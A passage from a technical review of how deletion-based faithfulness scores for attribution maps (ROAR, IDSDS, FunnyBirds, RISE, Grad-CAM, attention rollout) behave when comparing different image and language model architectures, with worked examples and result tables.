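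LIME may be faithful on ViT-S and worthless on the ResNet, because it builds its maps from masked images and the bias affects those too. Or the ResNet's maps may be reasonable and the test unable to detect it. Jain and colleagues then trained a new ResNet with half the squares blacked out, and its maps clearly beat random ones. This shows that training on images with missing squares matters, but the experiment changed the model, the maps and the test inputs at once, so it doesn't settle which explanation was right for the original ResNet.

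The comparison also removed patches differently for the two architectures, blacking out squares for the ResNet and dropping tokens for ViT-S. When Jain and colleagues blacked out squares for ViT-S as well, it still showed far less bias than the ResNet, though more than it had with dropped tokens. The bias therefore depends on both the model and the removal method, so using black squares for one architecture and token removal for another tests the two models differently.

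Removing irrelevant parts of an image can also change a vision transformer's prediction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant regions changes the label to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible.

One way to measure the bias is to remove features at random and compare how often the model predicts each class before and after. The two sets of frequencies are compared using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they match. This doesn't require attribution maps, so an evaluator could compute it for every model before comparing maps. However, it misses errors that cancel out. For example, if equal numbers of scans switch from "tumor" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumor", the measured bias is zero.

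### Why no fill value is neutral for every model

If black squares cause trouble, removed parts can be filled with something else. Picard and colleagues tried eleven fills on a ResNet50, including black, average colors, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The choice of fill changed the deletion ranking of the attribution methods much more than the insertion ranking, though the insertion ranking was less stable on a vision transformer.

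A linear model shows why the fill matters. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, overwriting feature $i$ with the value $c$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - c)$. With a black fill, $c=0$, so the best removal order sorts the features by $w_i x_i$. RISE and Integrated Gradients with a black reference both give this order. If the fill instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the feature, the output changes by $w_i/2$ on average, so the best order depends only on the weights.

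(Picard and colleagues conclude that ranking by the plain gradient, largest weight first, is optimal under this noise. Their proof has the order backwards. The noise is positive on average, so it raises the output wherever the weight is positive, and the lowest deletion score comes from removing the features with the smallest weights first. The best order still depends on the fill.)

Picard and colleagues also measured how far the altered images were from the training data, using the distance to the nearest training example in the network's internal representation. They then identified the steps that account for 80% of each score's area. These steps mostly involved out-of-distribution images for insertion and images close to the training data for deletion. They conclude that insertion mainly reflects how the model handles out-of-distribution images, and that deletion could be reliable with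 a good enough fill.

The conclusion about deletion seems too generous. In the example of models A and B, B's output collapses as soon as gaps appear, so the intact photograph alone supplies about half of the area under B's curve for the correct order. By this measure, B's deletion score would come largely from an ordinary image, even though the score is so low because of how B reacts to images with gaps.

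A fill should remove information while keeping the image close to the training data, but the common fills that removed more information also moved images further from that data. Some fills weren't neutral even on their own, since the ResNet often predicted a particular class with high confidence when given an image of only the fill.

Picard and colleagues therefore propose a separate fill for each model. They search for an image that sets all activations in the model's next-to-last layer to zero, so that only the constant terms of the last layer determine the output. The resulting images looked very different across nine ImageNet models, depending on the architecture, the training data and the data augmentation (random changes to training images).

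If an evaluator uses the same fill for every model, it may be nearly neutral for one model, while another may respond to it as it would to a crossword puzzle. Searching for a separate neutral fill for each model avoids this problem, but the models then receive different altered inputs, and the search may work better for some models than for others. An image that is neutral as a whole may also stop being neutral when an evaluator pastes part of it into a photograph.

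The same fill can affect even two versions of one model differently. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared a version of the language model Gemma-2b fine-tuned to classify film reviews with a version trained to follow general instructions. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. After they replaced important tokens with a mask token, 93% to 99% of texts were out-of-distribution for the instruction-following version, but at most 0.5% were for the fine-tuned one. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh suggest that fine-tuning may only have made the model worse at recognizing unusual text, so the low figure doesn't prove that it handles gaps sensibly.

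Their solution is to have another language model rewrite the masked words as fluent text that favors a different label. The score is the percentage of tokens they have to mask before the rewritten text changes the prediction, up to a limit of 50%. With one of the rewriting models, they had to mask 33.5% of tokens on the fine-tuned version and 41.4% on the instruction-following one when a gradient-based method chose the order. Random orders required 44.6% and 44.8%, so the method beat random by about 11 points on the fine-tuned version and 3 on the other. This comparison is fairer than one using mask tokens, but the 50% limit hides differences among texts that are hard to change. The score also depends on how good the rewriting model is.

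Generated replacements are riskier for images. Picard and colleagues point out that if a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator used to replace the snow will probably produce more snow. The evidence the classifier relied on then remains in the image.

### Retraining after each removal

Another approach is to make the model fit the damaged inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

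1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in each image with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better map.

A test with random pixels shows how much of the accuracy drop in an ordinary deletion curve can come from the altered images being unlike the training images. A ResNet-50 that classified 76.7% of ImageNet images correctly got only 0.5% right when 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced. Networks retrained on images altered this way reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed to classify the images was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

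ROAR requires a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks at each of five levels of removal, so testing one attribution method on one architecture takes 25 full training runs. Comparing training procedures would take 25 runs for every seed of every procedure.

A more basic problem is that ROAR tests new networks rather than the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. Their own demonstration shows that the original and retrained models can respond differently to the same removal. They fitted a linear model to 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. Removing the other twelve first quickly ruined the original model's accuracy but did no harm after retraining. They present this result as a success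 for ROAR.

But all 16 features share a source of noise. The fitted model uses the twelve uninformative features to cancel that noise in the other four, so it depends on the twelve as well. The test without retraining correctly showed this dependence, while ROAR correctly identified which features held information about the label.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) cites an extension of RemOve-And-Retrain (ROAR) that compares several models under one attribution method. If one architecture learns better than another from partial images, its accuracy will drop less after retraining, and its original maps will look less faithful for that reason alone. The altered images can also reveal the label, because removing the pixels in a map that outlines a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole for the new network to learn from. The paper also reports a persistent bias related to the blurriness of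 the maps, which is a concern if one architecture produces coarser maps than another.

### Making gaps familiar during training

Training a model on masked inputs once, before anyone computes attribution maps, avoids much of this. The model tested can then be the one people use. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* did this for a fixed number of masked tokens. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extended it to any number in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens.

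In tests on RoBERTa with 16 datasets and five seeds, the recipe did not reduce accuracy on intact texts. Training took roughly twice as many epochs (passes through the data), and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to converge on two artificial datasets.

Madsen and colleagues then checked whether the models could handle missing tokens. On fully masked texts, a model can only guess from the length, so it should at least match the accuracy of always choosing the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than that, while the models trained with masking reached it. A statistical test on the models' internal activations also found that texts masked according to an attribution map generally resembled the masked texts from training. The test can detect out-of-distribution inputs but can't prove that there are none. It is still useful because masking by attribution map is selective,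 while masking in training is random.

On these models, which were trained on masked text, attribution methods that mask tokens were consistently more faithful than gradient-based ones. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the training, which included masked texts like those the methods use. They couldn't confirm this by testing the same methods on ordinary RoBERTa models, because they consider the faithfulness measurement invalid for those models. Their results therefore show that masked training makes the faithfulness score easier to trust, but not how much it improves the attribution maps.

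In a comparison between models, every model would need the same masked training, with the same fill and the same range of masking rates. Even then, the extra training could change the behavior being compared. A model that has learned to answer from partial texts may rely on several redundant clues where it used to rely on one. If a researcher wants to know whether robust training improves explanations, masked fine-tuning afterwards might weaken the difference being studied. Including the masking from the start of training avoids this, but isn't possible for models that someone else has already trained. The same concern applies to IDSDS, which uses a similar fine-tuning step for image patches.

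Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that takes much less computation than retraining. It leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear transformation to its logits, $Wz+b$, preferably with a separate $W$ and $b$ for each fraction of features removed. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction on an input with features removed matches the model's original prediction on the intact input. On several medical datasets, MCal reduced missingness bias about as well as retraining or better, although retraining did best on the brain scans.

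But that objective is questionable for deletion curves. If the removed region contains the tumor, the prediction should change, yet MCal's training still rewards the answer "tumor". The correction could therefore hide a real loss of evidence along with the reaction to strange inputs, and it could hide more of that loss in one model than in another.

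## A deletion score designed for comparing models

A deletion curve adds up a model's outputs, whose scale differs between models, and most of those outputs come from badly damaged inputs. The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) of Hesse and colleagues avoids both problems by removing one patch at a time from an otherwise intact image and using only the order of the resulting drops in output. Researchers had correlated attributions with single deletions before, but IDSDS adds a training step that makes missing patches familiar to the model. Hesse and colleagues used the score to compare ImageNet models.

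### From patches to a correlation

The evaluator works through these steps:

1. Divide every image into a grid of equal patches, normally 4 by 4.
2. Fine-tune the model on its training images, blanking one randomly chosen patch in half of them.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on an intact test image and record the logit of the target class.
4. Blank one patch, run the model again, and record how far the logit falls. Restore the patch and do the same for each of the others.
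5. Compute the fine-tuned model's attribution map for the intact image and add up the attributions within each patch.
6. Rank the patches by drop and by total attribution, compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, and average it over the test images.

If no patches tie, the correlation for an image with $P$ patches is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{m=1}^{P}\delta_m^2}{P(P^2-1)}$$

where $\delta_m$ is the difference between patch $m$'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and a random ranking gives 0 on average.

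Suppose a model gives a photograph of a cow a logit of 10 for "cow", and the evaluator uses only four patches.

| Patch | Logit without it | Drop | Rank by drop | Total attribution | Rank by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4.0 | 6.0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Body | 7.0 | 3.0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Grass | 9.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sky | 10.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The map puts the grass above the body, so two patches are off by one rank each, and $r = 1 - 6 \times 2/60 = 0.8$. The sky's drop is negative because the model is slightly more confident without it. A map that instead swapped the head and the body would also score 0.8, although the head matters twice as much as the body.

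### Why the score suits comparisons between models

Applying any strictly increasing function to the logits in the table, such as dividing them by a temperature, keeps the four logits in the same order. The drops therefore keep their ranks, and the map's score does not change. Differences in confidence that only stretch or compress the target logit thus have no effect on the score. The score's limits are also the same for every model, so the perfect maps for the linear models $f_1$ and $f_2$, which had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and 0.90, would both score 1.

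This protection is incomplete because IDSDS uses a single logit. The shared term that Lerma and Lucas describe leaves every probability unchanged but can still reorder the drops. Using the log-odds of the target class instead would prevent this.

Unlike the holes in ROAR, those in IDSDS can't give away the class, because a random number picks the patch. If $M$ is the mask and $C$ the class, then knowing the class says nothing about the mask, so $H(M \mid C) = H(M)$, where $H$ is entropy. The information they share is

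$$I(C;M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C) = 0.$$

The masks don't depend on the attribution method either, so one fine-tuned model serves for every method. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours.

Hesse and colleagues say that training matches testing exactly. Half of the training images are intact, and the rest are each missing one of sixteen patches, with every patch removed equally often. At test time, the evaluator compares the intact image with its sixteen damaged versions, one at a time, which gives the same proportions. The model has therefore seen such images, but it may not have learned to handle them equally well. When each image was missing the patch whose removal did the most damage, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 12 percentage points for ResNet-50 but only 4 for B-cos ResNet-50, a variant designed to be explainable.

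### Does the fine-tuned model represent the original?

IDSDS evaluates explanations of the fine-tuned model rather than the original, so Hesse and colleagues checked how much fine-tuning changed each model. For ten of their eleven models, accuracy on intact images changed by between −0.7 and +1.3 points. BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from windows 33 pixels wide, improved by 4.2 points, so its fine-tuned version is a less exact substitute for the original.

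They also compared outputs and maps before and after fine-tuning:

| Models compared | Average difference in target probability | Average difference in Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, before and after | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| VGG-16, before and after | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both before | 0.133 | 0.193 |

Fine-tuning changed each network much less than switching to the other architecture would have. Randomly selected channels in the last convolutional layer also responded most strongly to nearly the same images as before. But IDSDS depends on how the model responds to missing patches. Fine-tuning is meant to change that response, and none of these checks measures it.

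Comparing these results with the same score on the original ResNet-50 comes closer to a comparison of models. The rankings of attribution methods before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89, but the leader changed. Grad-CAM led on the original network with 0.342, ahead of Integrated Gradients with a uniform reference image at 0.261. After fine-tuning, Integrated Gradients led with 0.255, and Grad-CAM fell to 0.236. The scores are compatible with two explanations: Grad-CAM may have benefited from the original network's reaction to unfamiliar holes in the images, or the network may have learned to rely on different evidence during fine-tuning.

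Someone choosing a model can avoid the question by deploying the fine-tuned version, since it is about as accurate, but an auditor who has to explain a model already in use doesn't have that option.

### How stable are the rankings?

Hesse and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning and the test with two other fills, random noise and blur. The resulting rankings of attribution methods had correlations of 0.99 and 0.96, respectively, with the ranking under blank patches. Picard and colleagues found ordinary deletion rankings much more sensitive to the fill. The fine-tuning may explain the difference, but Picard and colleagues also tried more fills and removed far more of each image.

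The number of patches mattered a little more. Rankings with 4 and 16 patches had a correlation of 0.93, and those with 16 and 64 patches had a correlation of 0.90. But with 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to tell apart. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight image models, found a similar weakness in another correlation-based score, "faithfulness correlation", which did little to separate the methods.

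Across five training seeds, the correlation between rankings was at least 0.996. But all five networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in their fine-tuning, so the result does not show how much IDSDS would vary between networks trained separately from the start.

More importantly, these figures all compare rankings of *methods* on a ResNet-50. Nobody has shown that the ranking of *models* holds when the fill or patch size changes. A coarser grid slightly favored coarse methods such as Grad-CAM, and it might favor some architectures too.

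### Which models score highest

Among ordinary architectures, VGG-16 had the highest scores, followed by ResNet-50 and then the vision transformer ViT-B/16. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) reports scores for all three models and reproduces the two published Integrated Gradients scores for ResNet-50 to within 0.003. With a uniform reference image, Integrated Gradients scored 0.494 on VGG-16, 0.252 on ResNet-50 and 0.137 on ViT-B/16. With a blank reference image, the scores were 0.400, 0.194 and 0.125.

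Hesse and colleagues also varied one design choice at a time. Scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and almost every method scored lower on a wider ResNet-50. Removing batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, raised the score of every method. Removing the remaining bias terms (constants added inside the network) raised nearly all the scores further. VGG networks showed the same effects of depth, normalization and bias terms, so these effects aren't specific to ResNets.

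Removing bias terms helps Input×Gradient, which multiplies the input by its gradient, because it makes the method equivalent to Integrated Gradients. Without biases, a network built from linear layers, ReLUs and pooling satisfies $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ for any positive $\alpha$. The gradient is then the same at every point on the line from the blank image to $x$, so the two methods produce exactly the same map. On the ordinary ResNet-50, which has biases, Input×Gradient scored 0.070 and Integrated Gradients 0.196. This equivalence doesn't explain why Grad-CAM and other methods improved as well.

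The highest scores came from models designed to be explainable. B-cos ResNet-50 scored 0.314 and BagNet-33 scored 0.797, against 0.255 for the best general-purpose method on the ordinary ResNet-50. But B-cos and BagNet were scored using their own built-in maps, so the attribution method differs along with the model. Measuring the effect of the architecture alone would require running the same method, such as Integrated Gradients, on all three models.

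Hesse and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to have lower best scores. They present this as the first large-scale empirical confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because most of the models are ResNet variants, and BagNet has both the lowest accuracy and by far the highest score. The trade-off also isn't uniform. For a given gain in accuracy, extra depth lowered IDSDS more than extra width did, and B-cos beat the ordinary ResNet-50's best score with only about one point less accuracy.

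### Models that cope well with missing patches

The published accuracies suggest another explanation for the differences between models. Subtracting each fine-tuned model's accuracy with the most damaging patch missing from its accuracy on intact images shows how much it depends on single patches:

| Fine-tuned model | Accuracy, intact images (%) | Points lost with the worst patch missing | IDSDS relative to ResNet-50 |
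|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 68.4 | 13.2 | much higher |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.7 | 18.2 | lower |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5 | 20.8 | mostly lower |
| ResNet-152 | 78.8 | 21.3 | lower |
| ResNet-101 | 77.9 | 22.0 | lower |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9 | 23.0 | – |
| ResNet-50, no normalization or biases | 73.3 | 25.2 | higher |
| VGG-16 | 72.1 | 25.8 | higher |
| ResNet-50, no normalization | 75.1 | 25.8 | higher |
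| ResNet-18 | 70.6 | 27.1 | higher |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 37.6 | higher |

Apart from BagNet, every model that loses less than ResNet-50 has lower scores, and every model that loses more has higher ones. If the rest of an image can make up for almost any missing patch, each deletion changes the logit only slightly. The order of the drops may then depend on small fluctuations that no attribution method could be expected to predict. Accuracy follows nearly the same pattern in this table, so we can't tell from these figures whether the scores differ because of accuracy or because of how much each model loses.

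The results in *DECAF* support this explanation. One of its reference maps assigns each patch the absolute value of the drop that IDSDS uses. This map would score 1 on every model if it kept the signs. Without them, it scored 0.673 on VGG-16, 0.378 on ResNet-50 and 0.062 on ViT-B/16. On the transformer, the deletions with the largest effects evidently raised the target logit almost as often as they lowered it. An attribution method that finds the most influential patches but ignores the direction of their influence would therefore score well on VGG-16 and poorly on ViT-B/16.

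An evaluator could test for fluctuations by computing the drops with two different fills and correlating the two rankings for each image. If the rankings agree on VGG-16 but not on ViT-B/16, the transformer's low scores reflect an unstable target at least as much as poor maps.

### FunnyBirds

Evaluators can remove objects more cleanly from synthetic images, because they can render the scene again without the object. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, did this with cartoon birds from 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They trained models on images in which some birds lacked one or more parts, so a bird without a beak was not an unusual input. Their single-deletion score is the correlation between the attribution within each part and the drop in the logit when that part is removed.

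They rescale the correlation to run from 0 to 1, so that 0.5 corresponds to chance. Converted back to ordinary correlations, their results are:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

VGG16 again beats ResNet-50, but so does the vision transformer, which came last on ImageNet. BagNet also loses its large lead, with its built-in map scoring 0.52, less than RISE on ViT-B/16. Removing the bias terms from a ResNet-50 raises the score for Integrated Gradients only from 0.18 to 0.20, which is less than the difference of about 0.04 between two training runs of the ordinary network. The architecture's effect on faithfulness therefore depends heavily on the task.

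The direction of the drops may help explain the transformer's recovery. In You's test on FunnyBirds, the absolute drops scored 1.000 on VGG16, 0.983 on ViT-B/16 and 0.757 on ResNet-50. Every part helps identify the species, so removing one nearly always lowers the logit, at least for VGG16 and the transformer. On both datasets, Integrated Gradients ranks the three architectures in the same order as the absolute drops. With three architectures this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that much of the ranking comes from how the models respond to deletions.

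FunnyBirds can also score explanations that aren't heatmaps, but only after a rule converts them into one number per part. ProtoPNet, for example, explains its predictions by pointing to similar patches in training images. It scores −0.52, worse than random, under a rule that spreads importance over a box around each matching patch. Hesse and colleagues warn that there may be no single correct rule and that comparisons between types of explanation need caution. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) re-examines the framework for networks like ProtoPNet.

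### What single deletions miss

Suppose a classifier recognizes a bicycle from either of its wheels. Its logit is

$$f = 6(x_1 \lor x_2) + 2x_3 + x_4$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the patches with the wheels, $x_3$ shows the saddle and $x_4$ the road. The wheels supply two-thirds of the logit, but deleting just one has no effect, as in the earlier OR model.

| Patch | Drop when deleted alone | Exact SHAP value |
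|---|---|---|
| Left wheel | 0 | 3 |
| Right wheel | 0 | 3 |
| Saddle | 2 | 2 |
| Road | 1 | 1 |

When tied patches are given their average rank, the SHAP map has a correlation of −0.78 with the drops, far worse than random. A map that assigns nothing to the wheels has a correlation of 1. Incremental deletion ranks the SHAP map higher. The average drop is 5.75 when the evaluator removes patches in the SHAP order, and 4.25 when the evaluator removes the saddle and road first.

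If the model needed *both* wheels, the SHAP values would stay the same, but deleting either wheel would lower the logit by 6, and the SHAP map would score 1. The same map of the same photograph can therefore score −0.78 on a model that treats the wheels as interchangeable and 1 on a model that needs both. Fine-tuning may make a model more likely to treat the wheels as interchangeable.

Using ranks also has a drawback: IDSDS can favor models that rely on many features, whereas raw comprehensiveness favors models that rely on few. Suppose only two of sixteen patches matter much, and deleting any of the others changes the logit by a tiny, slightly different amount. A map that ranks the two important patches correctly and the other fourteen at random scores 0.33 on average. If eight patches matter and the map ranks those eight correctly and the rest at random, it averages 0.88. Giving more weight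 to patches with large drops would help, but the score would then depend on the shape of the model's output scale again.

Patches are also coarse. In an image 224 pixels wide, each patch in a 4 by 4 grid is 56 pixels wide, enough to contain a small bird and the branch beneath it. In that case, a map that highlights the branch gets the same score as one that highlights the bird. Hesse and colleagues accept the coarse patches because deleting every pixel separately would take too much computation, and choosing pixels by their content could leak class information.

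A comparison should also leave out methods that build their maps from the same deletions. A map made by blanking each patch in turn and recording the drop scores 1 on every model by definition. KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by blanking combinations of the same patches, is similar enough to have an advantage. In You's tests it averaged 0.447 over the three architectures, the highest of any method. On FunnyBirds, where the evaluation replaced bird parts with inpainting or background texture, it scored 0.299, below the 0.324 for absolute single-deletion drops. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the reversal is consistent with Crothers and colleagues' concern about checking one perturbation-based explanation against another.

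### A better explanation or a more additive model?

BagNet's score of 0.797 has a fairly simple explanation. If a model's logit is a sum of patch contributions, $f(x) = \sum_m g_m(x_m)$, where $x_m$ is the content of patch $m$, then blanking patch $m$ changes only its own term, and the logit drops by $g_m(x_m) - g_m(\text{blank})$. Integrated Gradients with a blank reference image assigns the patch exactly the same total, so it scores 1 on any model of this form, however complicated the functions $g_m$ are. Apart from numerical error, any shortfall from 1 on other models comes from interactions between patches.

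BagNet comes close to this form because it adds up evidence from small windows, each of which can span only neighboring patches. Windows that cross a border between patches still create some interaction, which may partly explain why its score falls short of 1. In the FunnyBirds paper, Hesse and colleagues likewise suggest that BagNet does well because it processes pixels more independently. They also state that single deletion assumes a simplified model in which each part acts alone, and defend this by arguing that any explanation has to simplify.

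The distinction matters little to someone choosing a model. An attribution map has one number per feature and can't represent interactions between features, so a map of a nearly additive model leaves out less. A hospital that picked BagNet would get maps that better predict the effect of losing part of an image, but BagNet's ImageNet accuracy is about 8.5 points lower than ResNet-50's.

The distinction matters more to a researcher who wants to know why a score is low. The attribution method may be estimating the patches' effects incorrectly, or the effects of single patches may reveal little about how the model works, as with the bicycle. Deleting pairs of patches would help tell these cases apart. A 4 by 4 grid has 120 pairs, and in an additive model each pair's joint drop equals the sum of its two single drops. If the sums match and the score is still low, the problem is in the attribution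 method. If they don't match, a map can rank all the single-patch deletions correctly and still be misleading about the effect of deleting two patches together. This test would require fine-tuning on images with two missing patches as well, so that these inputs are also familiar to the model.

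## Whether one attribution method suits every architecture

A comparison between models is unfair if the attribution method works differently on each one, even if the score is sound. For example, Grad-CAM maps from two models can measure different things.

Grad-CAM uses the activations at one layer, and that layer's grid limits the detail in the map. For an image 64 pixels wide, ViT-Tiny, a plain vision transformer with patches 4 pixels wide, keeps a 16 by 16 grid through its last layer. Swin-Tiny, a transformer that merges neighboring patches from stage to stage, has only a 2 by 2 grid in its last stage. A Grad-CAM map from that stage has just four values, stretched over the whole image.

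In a plain vision transformer, the classifier usually reads only the class token, so the patch tokens cannot affect the output after the last layer. Their gradients there are exactly zero, and a Grad-CAM map computed at that point is blank. The evaluator has to use an earlier point in the network, which has no exact counterpart in convolutional networks.

Attention rollout works only on networks with a class token, so it can't be used on Swin-Tiny, which averages its final grid. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, rollout is defined on only one of the seven transformer variants. Gradient methods run on all seven, but Swin's windows can leave visible edges in the resulting maps. Training also matters, because training on misleading images can raise a network's faithfulness scores under gradient methods but not under others.

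RISE needs no access to the network's internals, but it needs a mask grid. An 8 by 8 grid has cells 8 pixels wide on a 64-pixel image and 32 pixels wide on a 256-pixel image, and the 32-pixel cells may be larger than the object that matters.

| Method | Settings to match where possible, and to report |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Layer, size of its grid, treatment of negative values, share of blank maps |
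| Attention rollout | How it combines attention heads and skip connections, and which models it can't run on |
| Gradients, Integrated Gradients | Output explained, reference input, number of steps, any smoothing |
| RISE | Number of masks, cell size, share of the image hidden, fill value |

Some of these settings can't be matched directly. If two networks have different grids, the evaluator can average every map over the same coarse regions before ranking them, which loses detail equally for both. The evaluator also needs to count blank maps separately, because sorting a map of identical values gives an arbitrary removal order and the resulting score gives no information about the network.

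### Four architectures on wafer maps

Jia and colleagues tested how much the pairing of model and method matters. They used WM-811K, a dataset of silicon wafer maps that show which chips failed. About 173,000 of the maps are labeled with one of eight defect patterns or "none". They trained DenseNet121, a ResNet18 with added attention modules, Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny from scratch, with three seeds each. One Swin-Tiny seed failed to train, so they replaced it with another.

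They explained ViT-Tiny with attention rollout and the other three with Grad-CAM, then computed deletion scores on 198 test maps per seed, or 594 per architecture. The fill value was zero, which marks pixels with no wafer on these maps. They also ran three checks on one seed per architecture: random removal orders, RISE with identical settings for every model (4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid), and the original methods with blur as the fill value.

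| Model and usual method | Usual method, three seeds | Usual method, one seed | Random order | RISE | Usual method, blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

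ViT-Tiny with rollout has by far the best score in the first column, where lower is better. It led on every seed and in eight of the nine classes. It is the least accurate of the four models, with a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 80%, against 90% for the two convolutional networks. Its lower accuracy doesn't explain its lead, because the ranking was the same on the 140 maps that all four models classified correctly. The order of the other models is less certain. On one seed, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 scored 0.512 and 0.514, although Jia and colleagues call the whole ranking unambiguous at every seed.

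Grad-CAM's gain over random orders was 0.035 on Swin-Tiny, 0.012 on ResNet18 and −0.036 on DenseNet121. The comparison is therefore between one explanation that worked and three that mostly didn't, so the ranking of those three means little.

Jia and colleagues explain the failures with their native-readout hypothesis, which holds that a method is more faithful the closer it is to the mechanism the model uses to make its prediction. Rollout uses the attention weights that carry information to the class token, whereas Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients.

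Low resolution is a simpler explanation. With their standard downsampling, both convolutional networks would also end in a 2 by 2 grid on images this small. That would fit the heatmaps, which mostly showed a blob in one quadrant that barely changed from wafer to wafer. A defect in the center of the wafer touches all four quadrants, so no ranking of quadrants can isolate it.

To separate the two explanations, Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, whose grid is much finer. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than random, and they conclude that the advantage comes from rollout and not from the fine grid. But they computed the map at the last transformer layer, and the example they print is blank. If they used that layer's output, the gradients were zero by construction and the experiment does not test Grad-CAM at a fine resolution. Their other test, which used only the last layer's attention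 from the class token, is more informative. That attention scored 0.367, so accumulating attention over all twelve layers does help.

### Does the gap lie in the method?

Under RISE, all four models score between 0.091 and 0.130. Jia and colleagues take this as evidence that the original gap came from the explanation methods rather than from what the models had learned. This is partly convincing, because RISE found removal orders that quickly destroyed the convolutional networks' predictions. Those networks therefore do rely on evidence that a map can locate, and Grad-CAM missed it.

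This doesn't show that the four models are equally easy to explain. RISE builds its maps with much the same operation that the deletion score uses to test them, and here both fill with zeros. If zeros change a network's output in an unusual way, RISE will highlight the pixels that cause the change when zeroed, and its deletion score will improve as a result. A better control would build the RISE maps with one fill value and score them with another. Jia and colleagues used blur only with the usual methods, where it moved ResNet18 from third place to first and ViT-Tiny from first to third. A change that large suggests the fill value could matter for RISE too.

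The RISE scores may also be close to the lowest possible. A curve with 20 steps that drops from 1 to 0 at the first step has an area of 0.025. Maps without a defect probably raise the minimum further, because a blank wafer has no defect either, so the model may keep predicting "none" until the end of the deletion. With the usual methods, this class had deletion scores between 0.59 and 0.87. If RISE did no better there, this one class of nine would contribute 0.07 to 0.10 to each model's average, and the remaining classes would average only about 0.01 to 0.04, leaving almost no room for differences between models. This is a guess, since the published RISE scores aren't broken down by class, but anyone who uses RISE as a control should check for it.

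The random orders also affect this comparison. DenseNet121 has the worst RISE score, 0.130 against 0.096 for Swin-Tiny, but its gain over random is 0.378, almost the same as Swin-Tiny's 0.379.

### A second dataset, where the control fails

Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison on MVTec AD, a dataset of photographs of products and materials such as metal nuts and leather, some of them damaged. The models started from ImageNet weights and classified each item as good or defective. The test used one seed and 200 photographs, all of defective items. RISE scores ranged from 0.656 to 0.938, and RISE was worse than the usual method on three of the four models.

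This test didn't include random orders, but the insertion scores can be used in their place. When both tests use the same fill value, a random order has the same expected insertion and deletion scores, because both average the output over random sets of visible pixels. Insertion minus deletion is therefore zero on average for a random order, and higher is better.

| Model | Deletion, usual method | Deletion, RISE | Insertion minus deletion, usual method | Insertion minus deletion, RISE |
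|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.433 | 0.019 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.400 | 0.218 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.273 | −0.001 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.085 | 0.136 |

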